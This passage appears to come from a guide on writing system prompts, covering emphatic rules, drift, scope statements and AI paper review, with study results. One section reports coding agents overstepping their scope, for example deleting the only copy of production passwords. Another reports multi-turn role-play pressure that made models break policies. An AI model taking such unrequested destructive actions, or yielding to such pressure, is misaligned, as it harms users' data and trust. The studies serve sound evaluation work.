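Emphatic rules are often left over from when models didn't follow plain ones. Anthropic says it initially gave Claude Code particularly strong guidance to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. It accepted that some of these rules, such as the old limit on code comments, would be wrong for some requests, because older models made more mistakes without them. Rigid rules can cause newer models to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid.

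Newer models may also take the wording more literally. OpenAI says that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, which inferred the writer's intent more freely. Given the instruction "NEVER accept a claim without challenging it", a more literal model might challenge even trivial details, such as a report's publication date, where an older model might have treated the instruction as an exaggeration.

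A simple calculation shows how the balance changes. Suppose that emphatic wording multiplies the odds of applying a rule by nine, whether or not the rule suits the case. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Model | Wording | Applies the rule where it should | Applies the rule where it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Plain | 50% | 2% |
| Older | Emphatic | 90% | 16% |
| Newer, more literal | Plain | 95% | 5% |
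| Newer, more literal | Emphatic | 99% | 32% |

For the older model, the emphasis adds 40 points where the rule is useful and 14 where it is harmful, compared with 4 and 27 for the newer one. The wording that works best for one model can therefore be a poor choice for its successor.

Neither company has published how often its models over-apply emphatic rules, so the size of the problem is unknown. Developers who change models should first try each emphatic rule in plain words, including on cases where the rule shouldn't apply. Rules against sycophancy need more care, because firmer wording may have reduced praise in the career-planning trial that Nepal and colleagues audited.

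### Drift in long conversations

Drift is the weakening of an instructed behaviour as a conversation grows longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that attention to the system prompt decays as other text accumulates. If a model attended equally to every token, a 300-token system prompt would receive 30% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 1% in a context of 30,000. Real attention is far from equal, but the remedy Li and colleagues proposed follows the same logic by reserving a minimum share of attention for the system prompt. This requires access to the model's internals.

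*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a small test of increasing a model's attention to the system prompt. The prompt told Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer only in French, while the user wrote in English for eight turns. Without the extra attention, the replies were 90% French in the first turn and 81% to 87% French in later turns. With it, they were 90% to 96% French over the last three turns, but the improvement was not statistically significant with 32 conversations per condition. In a separate test with long single replies, the extra attention made the model write about the instruction itself much more often.

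Longer conversations do not always cause much drift. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, wrote 300 behavioural policies for businesses and put them in the system prompts of six models. A policy might forbid a school's assistant to edit students' essays. When a user asked for something forbidden in the first message, the models clearly broke the rule in 0.2% to 3.9% of cases. When two to four permitted requests came first, they did so in 0.1% to 7.9% of cases, and only Llama 3.1 8B did noticeably worse.

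Pressure had a much larger effect. Another model planned conversations of up to seven turns to make the assistant break a rule, often through role play or gradual escalation. It succeeded for 25% of rules with GPT-4o and 84% with Qwen3 8B. The method exaggerates the effect of pressure, because a rule counted as broken if any of five strategies worked. Varshney and colleagues also used an AI judge that agreed only moderately with people. Even so, someone who wants a critical reviewer should worry about a user who keeps disputing its findings at least as much as about the number of messages.

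Adherence can also decline while a model works alone. In McMillan's sessions, the odds that Claude Code added the required comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At a constant rate,

odds at function *n* = odds at the first function × 0.944^(*n* − 1)

so the odds would halve after about twelve more functions. The real decline was uneven. Much of it occurred within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. It suggests that a model reviewing a report with twenty conclusions might examine the first few more carefully than the rest.

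### Reminders and corrections

Leins and colleagues compared ways of slowing drift in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns. Every four turns, four models rated the student's behaviour on 18 symptoms, such as losing focus, for a total of up to 54. Their ratings agreed closely. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had lost most of the assigned behaviour by the end.

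The researchers tried three kinds of inserted text:

- **Full restatement:** the complete persona prompt again.
- **Short reminder:** two sentences telling the model to remember its persona and continue accordingly.
- **Tailored correction:** two to four new sentences from a separate model, which compared the recent ratings with those at the start and picked out the behaviours that had become too weak or too strong.

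Full restatements and short reminders came either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. Tailored corrections came only when the score had moved that far. The software removed the inserted text from the context after one reply.

| Inserted text | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 7.6 |
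| Short reminder | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Short reminder | When the score moved | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full restatement | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full restatement | When the score moved | 38% | 12.9 |
| Tailored correction | When the score moved | 87% | 18.9 |

The third column compares how fast the score fell once reminders could take effect. It fell by 2.39 points every four turns without reminders and by 0.32 with tailored corrections, an 87% reduction (1 − 0.32/2.39). All the methods slowed the drift without stopping it.

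Waiting for signs of drift before intervening had no consistent advantage over intervening at fixed times. The score moved so often that the adaptive versions typically intervened at least as many times as the fixed ones. The adaptive versions also had to wait until the behaviour had changed, whereas the fixed ones could intervene earlier. A developer who plans to insert the same text each time can therefore use a fixed schedule and skip the monitoring.

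Restating the persona in full worked somewhat better than the short reminder, perhaps because the reminder relies on the model to find the persona in a distant system prompt. The difference was significant when the researchers pooled all the conversations, but not within either of the two symptom levels they tested. Both had a brief effect. Under the fixed schedule, scores hardly changed over the four turns after an insertion, and fell by about five points over four turns without one. That comparison includes the early turns before any reminder, so it somewhat exaggerates the difference.

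The advantage of tailored corrections is large, but the test favoured them. The model that wrote the corrections received ratings of the same 18 symptoms that later determined the score, so it could target what the judges measured. Leins and colleagues also changed several things at once. Their corrections were new each time, responded to the conversation and named particular behaviours, and any of these could explain part of the result. The task was also to play a student, which is quite different from judging evidence.

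Shin's file-checking experiment also supports correcting a specific fault. After models ignored the instruction to open files one at a time, a single correction made them comply in all 30 sessions that began with the plain request. The correction followed a visible failure, so the model had a definite action to change.

In a long review, the developer's software could repeat the main behavioural instructions before each chapter of the report. It could also have a second model check whether the reviewer has withdrawn any objections. If the reviewer has, a useful correction would name the change: "You dropped your objection to the sample size after the user disagreed. Restore it unless the user gave new evidence." The last clause matters because a reviewer should give up an objection when the user shows that it was wrong.

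## How can an instruction be kept to the task it was written for?

A system prompt stays in the context for every request, so an instruction written for one task can affect others. Stating which tasks the instruction covers reduces this problem, but models often misjudge whether an instruction applies, even when its limits are explicit. Adding the instruction to the context only when a task needs it prevents the problem, as long as the model or its software can recognize when it is needed.

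### Why standing instructions leak

The referee section bans softening a finding, and without a scope statement, nothing limits that ban to reviews. When the user moves on to a translation, the obedience account implies that the model should still follow the ban, and the mixture account implies that the ban is still evidence that a critic is replying. Either way, the model has to infer where the writer meant the instruction to apply.

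*Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example of a system instruction to avoid content involving real public figures. If a user asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift, a model that gives the system prompt priority should refuse. The writer may have been thinking only of fake images or insults, but the instruction as written covers any content involving a real public figure.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) measured how well models set aside a stored preference when it doesn't fit the situation. The two situations in each of its 1,227 pairs had the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference suited only one of them. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were told to use stored preferences when relevant. When they wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and answered both suitably in only 4%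 to 18%. These figures exclude pairs in which an answer hedged between two options.

One user drank only hand-poured coffee but had just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later, but correctly picked the urn when given four ready-made replies. Seven of the eight models got 54% to 66% of pairs right in this multiple-choice version, so they often picked a suitable answer that they would not have written. The test used stored preferences rather than behavioural instructions, and an AI judge scored the written answers, but the results show that current models have difficulty ignoring standing text.

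### Five kinds of scope statement

A writer can limit an instruction by task, material, action or time, or by saying which instruction takes precedence in a conflict. The table gives an example of each for the referee prompt.

| Limit | Wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Apply these instructions when the user asks you to assess a research report, not when they ask for a summary, translation or edit. | Objections in a translation |
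| Material | Judge only the attached report, not the user's messages or the journal's guidelines. | Criticism of how the user worded a question |
| Action | Describe flaws in your reply. Do not edit the report or contact its writers. | Unrequested changes to the file |
| Time | Start when the user asks for a review. Stop when you have delivered it and answered any questions about it. | A referee's manner in later conversation |
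| Precedence | If the user asks for a gentler review, soften the wording but keep every serious flaw. | A request about tone that removes findings |

*Test, then Route* (2026) divides a conditional rule into a test, an action for inputs that pass and an action for inputs that fail. For example, a prompt might send messages that mention a refund to billing and all others to support. Scope statements often omit the action for inputs that fail. "These instructions do not apply to translations" exempts translations from refereeing but doesn't specify what the model should do instead. Adding "Translate every claim faithfully, even if you doubt it" supplies the missing action.

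Precedence statements also vary in completeness. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample wordings at three levels. A vague one tells the model to respect the instruction hierarchy. An explicit one ranks system instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. The most complete versions add a fallback, such as asking for clarification when the model cannot resolve the conflict. For the referee prompt, a fallback could be "If you cannot satisfy both instructions, say which one you left out." That would help when a model silently chooses between personas, as Lee and colleagues observed.

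Conditional instructions are uncommon, making up 2.9% of the instructions in *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a large collection of prompts from program code. They can also be harder to follow. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 707 long prompts based on real applications. GPT-4o met 58% of plain requirements but only 35% of conditional ones, and every other model also did worse on the conditional ones. The researchers counted a conditional requirement only when its condition held, so the test measured whether models followed these instructions where they applied, not whether they also followed them elsewhere. The models are now old, and the conditional requirements may have been harder in other ways. Still, a developer who adds a scope statement should check that the model still follows the instruction on its intended task.

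### Scope statements and unrequested actions

The most direct evidence that scope statements change behaviour comes from coding agents, models that can run commands and edit files. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave these agents harmless tasks that left room to do more than the user asked. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a directory containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

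The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 such scenarios, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the user had authorised. A program then checked the agent's actions and the resulting files for anything outside that scope.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overstepped with the block | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
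| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

For GLM-4.6, 17.1% is 13 of the 76 scenarios. Since it never overstepped with the block, all 13 differences were in the same direction. If the block had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of such a one-sided result would be

2 × (1/2)^13 ≈ 0.00024

The simplest reading of the results is that scope statements work. Qu and colleagues emphasise a different reading, that an agent with a written scope checks its actions against the text and stops inferring boundaries for itself. They therefore argue that a test of an agent's judgement should not spell out the limits. The results fit both readings, but leaving one boundary out of the written scope would help to separate them, because an agent that only matches text would be likely to cross it. The agents evidently infer some boundaries, since GLM-4.6 stayed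 within scope in 63 of the 76 scenarios even without a written scope.

A writer should not rely on a list of forbidden actions to prevent actions it omits. A general rule, such as "Ask before taking any action not listed here", may cover some of the gaps.

The effect is probably smaller in general use. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the difference as an upper bound. In a larger set of 500, they also varied the style of the request, the files and other features. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios in this set that didn't indicate the scope and 11.8% of those that stated it explicitly, a difference that could be due to chance.

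The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the 500 scenarios in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% of completed runs in OpenHands, an agent program that tends to ask the user before continuing. Even in OpenHands, GLM-4.6 once deleted a file marked "do not delete", although the prompt stated the scope explicitly. When a mistake would do serious harm, making the action impossible is safer, for example by giving a reviewing agent read-only access to the report.

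### Can a model judge what applies?

A scope statement works only if the model can distinguish cases within the scope from cases outside it. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability using facts instead of instructions. It paired 959 multiple-choice questions with true statements about the wrong time, place or entity. For example, a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 might come with the figure for 2016. Six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions without reasoning first.

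On questions that the models could answer correctly unaided, an out-of-scope statement in 29.3% of cases led them to the wrong answer it supported. The researchers then asked the models directly, for 200 of the questions, whether the statement applied. The models recognised that it did not in only 62.4% of cases, although each statement gave its scope. Llama 3.1 8B judged 65 of the 200 statements correctly, and Gemma 3 12B judged 194 correctly.

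Models gave the misleading answer less often when they had judged the statement inapplicable, but they still gave it to 20.3% of those questions, compared with 66.1% of the questions where they had judged the statement applicable. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may not have noticed that the statement was inapplicable while answering.

Wang and colleagues also tried instructing models to use only evidence that applied to the exact entity, time, population and conditions in the question. The models were not to correct the evidence from their own knowledge, and were to choose "insufficient information" if no applicable evidence settled the question. The table shows the results when the only evidence was out of scope.

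| Answer | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading answer | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| "Insufficient information" | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |

Most of the remaining misleading answers came from one model, OLMo 2 13B, which still gave them 62.6% of the time. The average for the other five fell from 20.6% to 5.5%. The loss of correct answers here is unsurprising, because the instruction told the models not to use their own knowledge. But accuracy also fell from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models had only the right evidence, mostly because they chose wrong options rather than abstaining. The instruction changed several things at once, so the study can't show which change lowered accuracy.

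A general instruction to judge applicability had mixed effects on larger models too. Lu, Wu and Zhang tried a stricter prompt that distinguished between a preference being true and being applicable. In written answers, GPT-6 Astra applied the preference in both situations 54% of the time, down from 71%, and its rate of suitable pairs rose from 18% to 27%. In the multiple-choice version, Claude Opus 5 used the preference in unsuitable situations 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%. However, seven of the eight models also used it less often where it fit.

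"Apply these instructions only where appropriate" is therefore a weak scope statement, because it leaves the difficult judgement to the model. Naming the tasks leaves less to infer. Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests also saying what to do outside the scope. When they supplied the right evidence alongside the out-of-scope statement, misleading answers fell to 0.9%. By analogy, a positive instruction for translations may work better than a note that the referee instructions don't apply to them, though the study did not test such instructions.

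### Scope within a single reply

An instruction may also apply to only part of a reply. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, represent a checkable requirement *c* as

*c* = ⟨*S*, *T*, *R*⟩

The scope *S* is the part of the reply that the requirement governs, the target *T* is what to measure there, and the range *R* is the set of permitted values. In "Under each objection, quote at least one passage", the scope is every objection, the target is the number of quoted passages, and the range is one or more. A scope can be the whole reply, every unit of one kind, a particular position, or the units that meet a condition. Writers can also nest scopes, as in "the final sentence of every paragraph".

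This division makes gaps in a draft easier to find. "Include page numbers" has a target but leaves out which statements need them. "Keep objections short" has a scope and a target but no range.

Models follow requirements for the whole reply more reliably than those for parts of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 71.5% of requirements for the whole reply and 56.6% to 61.0% of those for parts of it, depending on the kind of scope. Qwen3 8B met 53.7% of requirements for the whole reply and 32.7% of those with nested scopes.

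Training can narrow this gap. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning with partial credit for near misses. The credit for each measurement was

*r* = *e*^(−3*v*)

where *v* is the size of the miss relative to the limit. If the prompt requires exactly five sentences and the reply has six, *v* is 0.2 and the credit is 0.55, whereas an all-or-nothing score would be zero. Compliance rose to 67.2% for the whole reply and 61.2% for nested scopes. A developer who can't retrain the model could remove the need for a nested scope by requesting each part of the review separately.

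### Exceptions and rules that adapt

Prompts can cause trouble when people move them to another model or task. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the writer and researcher Gwern Branwen describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models could not do simple copy-editing on blog posts. Branwen traced the problem to an old ChatGPT system prompt that the user had pasted into Claude. The prompt made Claude say almost nothing. Branwen does not quote it, so the exact cause is unclear, but an instruction to be brief could have stopped Claude from listing the corrections that a copy-editor needs to give.

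Branwen's prompts contain explicit exceptions. The Gemini 3 prompt includes the instruction "Always be concise", but its creative writing section includes "Ignore conciseness rules". Another rule requires one sentence per line in final drafts and prohibits this layout in outlines and answers to questions. The Claude prompt ranks competing goals as "accuracy > concision > elegance". Branwen dropped some useful rules to fit ChatGPT's 1,500-character limit but kept the exception for creative writing.

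The word "Always" contradicts the exception that follows it. "Be concise, except in creative writing" would put the limit in the rule itself. Branwen informally checked the prompts for obvious damage by asking each model for a short story about an aunt who becomes the villain Ming the Merciless, a task far from the prompts' rules for research and code. Someone writing a referee prompt could similarly ask for a translation or a birthday message and look for criticism that doesn't belong there.

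Exceptions work when the writer can foresee them. The alternative is a rule that adapts to the case. For example, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's limit on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The model then writes many comments in a heavily commented file and few in a sparsely commented one, so neither case needs an exception.

This kind of rule works only if there is something suitable to match. A new project has no surrounding code, and a badly commented file sets a poor example. In the referee prompt, "Judge the report by the standards of its field" would let the model expect a control group in a drug trial but not in a history of medicine. That instruction would not cover whether the user wants a review, so the prompt would still need to specify which tasks it applies to.

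### Loading instructions only when a task needs them

A developer can also keep an instruction out of the context until it is relevant, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. Anthropic moved Claude Code's review instructions into separate files, called skills. It uses the same method for some tools, and the model has to search for the full definition of such a tool before using it.

For the referee prompt, the system prompt could contain a single line: "Before assessing a research report, open the review instructions." The model would read the full section only after a user asked for a review. If a user asked for a translation in a new conversation, the referee persona and the ban on softening would never enter the context. This also saves space and leaves fewer instructions that could conflict.

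A control test in PairPref compared answers written with and without the stored preferences in the context. The researchers scored how far each answer relied on the preference, from 0 to 100. In the unsuitable situations, six models averaged between 65 and 84 with the preferences and between 8 and 16 without them. But removing the preferences also lowered the scores in suitable situations, from between 78 and 88 to between 11 and 16. The benefit of loading preferences on demand therefore depends on loading them in the right situations.

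Selecting instructions by topic is not enough to keep them to their task. A filter that checked whether a preference was relevant to the request marked it relevant in both situations for 98.6% of the pairs. Similarly, requests to review a report and to translate it have the same topic, so a filter that looks for the words "research report" would load the referee instructions for both.

If the model has to choose when to open the file, it may fail to do so, and the user then gets an ordinary, agreeable review. A product with separate functions can avoid this by having its software insert the referee section when the user clicks a "Review" button. Once loaded, the section normally stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, so the developer should remove it after the review, start a new conversation for the next task or include a time limit in the section.

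## Can a prompt make a model a more critical reviewer?

Detailed instructions can make a model find many more errors in scientific papers. In one large test, replacing a one-sentence prompt with a long set of instructions raised detection rates by up to 40 percentage points, although one model gained almost nothing in one of the two fields tested. The long prompt specified what to check and how, so the gain is not evidence that a critical tone works.

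### Stance and procedure

A prompt can make a model judge papers more strictly, or it can give the model more checks to carry out. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes, reviews and revises research papers, had a strict and a lenient version of its reviewer prompt. Changing the strictness can change a model's verdict on a paper even if the model makes the same checks.

Reviewers can find some errors only by doing a check. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in real papers and counted how many each reviewer found. A sentence in one paper described a method that was about 200 times faster than the alternative and cut a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. They changed the 4 minutes to 6. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, and 780 / 200 = 3.9, so the altered figure contradicts the rest of the sentence. A reviewer who skips this division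 will miss the error, however stern they are.

### Planted errors in 30 papers

The researchers used 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the models' training data ended. They made three altered copies of each paper and kept one clean copy. Each altered copy had four errors, one each in a citation, a number, an equation and something more general, such as whether the abstract matched the results. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed second decimal place, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to 115. One paper had too few equations to alter, which left 357 errors in total.

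Three models from different companies decided by majority whether a review had found each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models counted the error as found but the researcher did not, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

In the one-sentence prompt, the researchers asked for a referee report "as if you were a journal referee", so it already included a persona instruction. The long prompt had 978 lines and almost 6,000 words. It combined the instructions from SKEPTHICAL, the same researchers' review system, which divides the work among several models. These instructions include a checklist of general problems, a comparison of quantities across sections, and a search for "phantom evidence", meaning results that a paper mentions but never presents. The researchers also wrote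 a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each.

The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers, while the other three models had no tools.

| Model | Field | One sentence | 471 words | 978 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
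| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

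Compared with the one-sentence prompt, the long prompt added 25 points for Gemini in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 17 and 28 points, and GPT-5.5 gained 1 and 17. GPT-5.5's gain in astrophysics could easily be due to chance, since its sign reversed in 39% of random resamples of the papers. All the other gains were significant.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. In both fields, GPT-5.5 found more errors with a one-sentence prompt than Gemini did with a 978-line prompt. Each of the three companies has since released newer models, and instructions help less when a model makes these checks by default.

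With the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's detection of citation errors in machine learning rose from 13% to 58%, although it could not look up the cited papers. It must already have had enough knowledge of the literature to question these citations, but seldom used that knowledge until it was prompted to examine them. Its detection of general errors rose by only 2 points in machine learning and 9 in astrophysics, and neither change was significant.

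Both prompts asked for a review and the shorter one assigned the referee role, so the gain must come from what the longer prompt added, which was mostly a list of things to check and ways to check them. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test a prompt that only demanded a harsher review, so their results cannot show the effect of tone alone.

### How the prompt changed the use of tools

The effect was particularly large in Claude Code, where the long prompt added 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. The model, tools and papers were the same under both prompts. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code just read the paper and replied. It found significantly fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 in a single request with no tools, so tool access alone did not help.

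With the long prompt, Claude Code typically took nine steps per astrophysics paper and wrote 21 multi-line programs across the whole set of papers to check calculations. Its detection rate for numerical errors in astrophysics rose from 42% to 91%, and for mathematical errors from 19% to 71%. The extra work made a review about five times as expensive and raised the typical time from 1.4 to 8.7 minutes.

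Some instructions had no such effect. The prompt encouraged Claude Code to use a program for symbolic mathematics, but it never did. It also never opened a cited paper, although it could download them. In SKEPTHICAL, software retrieves the cited papers and gives them to a model, so the model cannot skip this step. SKEPTHICAL found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code with the long prompt. The two did not differ significantly in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better.

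A developer who needs a particular check should therefore have software do it or give the model the material for it. For a research report, software could extract each table and send it to the model with the sentences that cite it. This makes the comparison harder for the model to skip than an instruction to check the tables would.

### What to look for and how to look for it

The long prompt tells the model which kinds of error to look for and how to find them. The 471-word prompt also lists the kinds of error but includes little on how to find them. In Claude Code, it still produced most of the gain, with 24 of the 32 points in astrophysics and 32 of the 39 in machine learning.

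The remaining 5,500 words had mixed effects on the models without tools. In astrophysics, Gemini found 16 points more with the long prompt than with the short one, Claude Opus 4.7 found about the same, and GPT-5.5 found 8 points fewer. In Claude Code, the long prompt added 7 to 8 points in both fields, mostly in citations and general errors. Detailed procedures may be more useful to a model that can carry them out with tools.

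GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found about as many errors in total as SKEPTHICAL, a much more complicated system that uses models from three companies. GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, compared with 70.6% and 76.7% for SKEPTHICAL. Neither difference was significant.

However, the short prompt names the same four categories that the researchers used to plant the errors, so it revealed which kinds of error to look for. The test did not measure whether the models found flaws outside these categories, and a list of error types could draw attention away from other flaws. A review prompt should therefore end its list with an open request, such as "Then name any other problem that would change the conclusions."

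The test still supports naming specific errors in a review prompt. The referee example tells the model to check figures against tables, but doesn't mention calculations within the text or agreement between sections. A developer could add two lines:

> Recalculate every percentage, ratio and total for which the report gives the numbers.
> Compare each claim in the summary with the section that supports it.

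### How many of the criticisms were wrong?

A reviewer that objects to everything would find every planted error, so the researchers also examined the reviews of the clean copies. They defined the false-positive rate as

false-positive rate = clearly false flags / all flags

where a flag is a definite claim that something in the paper is wrong. It is therefore the share of criticisms that are wrong, and does not measure how many sound passages the model attacks. A clean copy may contain real mistakes by its authors, so a flag on it can be correct. Tentative objections did not count as flags, which means that a model could lower its rate by hedging.

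| Model | Field | One sentence | 471 words | 978 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 3.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 5.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 9.2% | 21.4% | 13.0% |
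| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 7.4% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 7.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

The short prompt raised the false-positive rate in every case. In astrophysics, the long prompt kept the rate between 3% and 6%, perhaps because its detailed procedures made the models test an objection before reporting it. This advantage over the short prompt mostly disappeared in machine learning, where the two prompts had similar rates for Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7.

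A higher rate doesn't always mean more false alarms. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false flags out of 131 with the one-sentence prompt and 9 out of 69 with the long one:

12/131 = 9.2%  9/69 = 13.0%

The long prompt reduced the number of false flags, but it reduced the total number of flags by a larger proportion, so the average flag became less reliable. This happened because the prompt roughly halved the number of general criticisms, which are seldom wrong. Comparing two prompts therefore requires the counts as well as the rate of false flags.

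Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. A developer could require the model to show a calculation or a counterexample with every mathematical objection.

These false-positive figures are less certain than the detection rates. SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, which may favour SKEPTHICAL. The three models that judged general flags agreed only weakly (correlations between 0.32 and 0.58), and no person checked their verdicts.

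### Criticism that only looks more expert

A prompt can also make criticism look more expert without making it more accurate. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, with reviews by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The ordinary prompt followed the conference's instructions. The expert prompt kept the same output format but put more weight on the importance of the research, the match between claims and evidence, alternative explanations and robustness.

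The researchers tried the expert prompt on 600 papers, of which a third had been accepted, a third rejected and a third withdrawn. A model then labelled every weakness and question in the reviews. For example, a weakness scored 1 for depth of argument if it only made a claim, 2 if it cited evidence, 3 if it explained why the evidence mattered, and up to 5 if it dealt with a counterargument.

| Measure | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
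|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses about concepts, significance or the paper's limits | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Depth of argument, from 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Complexity of questions | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Questions that guide a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

To see whether the expert prompt made the model more like a human reviewer, Yang and colleagues calculated

gap reduction = |ordinary − human| − |expert − human|

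which is positive if the expert prompt moved the model closer. They did this for each paper, but the averages in the table show the pattern. The gap in the share of weaknesses about larger questions shrank from 7 points to 4. For depth of argument, the reduction is 0.19 − 1.38 = −1.19, so the expert prompt moved the model much further from the human reviewers. It also reduced the share of questions that would help an author revise the paper. Overall, the prompt mostly strengthened tendencies that the model already had.

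Differing from human reviewers is not necessarily a fault, because someone who wants to know why a flaw matters may prefer a model that explains its reasons over a reviewer who doesn't. The study also did not check whether the criticisms were correct, so its results do not conflict with the gains in error detection.

The size of the change in argument depth is uncertain, because Gemma both wrote the reviews and labelled them in the main analysis. Its labels agreed only weakly with a human audit on whether a weakness included explicit reasoning (a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.73 for Qwen3 32B). Still, the result is a reason not to judge a review prompt by how thorough the reviews sound.

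The expert prompt also mostly named subjects to emphasise, whereas the long prompt in the error-detection test asked for specific checks.

### Dividing the review into stages

A developer can write a separate prompt for each kind of problem instead of putting every check in one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used this design at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in addition to the human reviews. It ran on GPT-5 and cost less than a dollar per paper.

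The prompts came in layers. A base instruction, included at every stage, asked for a factual and objective review without scores or a recommendation. Five further prompts then examined the paper in turn:

- **Story:** whether the paper addresses a real gap and its evidence supports the main claim.
- **Presentation:** whether a researcher can follow the text.
- **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate. The model could run code here.
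- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms and tables are right. The model could also run code here.
- **Significance:** how the work compares with published research, which the model could search for online.

In response to another prompt, the model combined the findings into a draft. The researchers then used a self-critique prompt to have the model check the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and a final prompt to have it write a corrected version. They have not published the exact wording, because authors could use it to write papers that exploit the system.

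To test the system, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The table compares a single review prompt with the system's stage for each kind of error and with its final review.

| Kind of planted error | Single prompt | Stage for that kind | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
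| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

Each stage was better than the other four at finding its own kind of error, which is good evidence that the prompts directed the model's attention. But the overall gain of 21 points could have other causes, because the system also made many more requests than the single prompt, had tools at some stages and checked its own draft. The researchers did not measure false positives.

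Some of the planted errors were trivial. Two people examined 35 of them and agreed that 22 were worth mentioning in a review, including only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. A system can therefore score well on this test partly by reporting minor faults.

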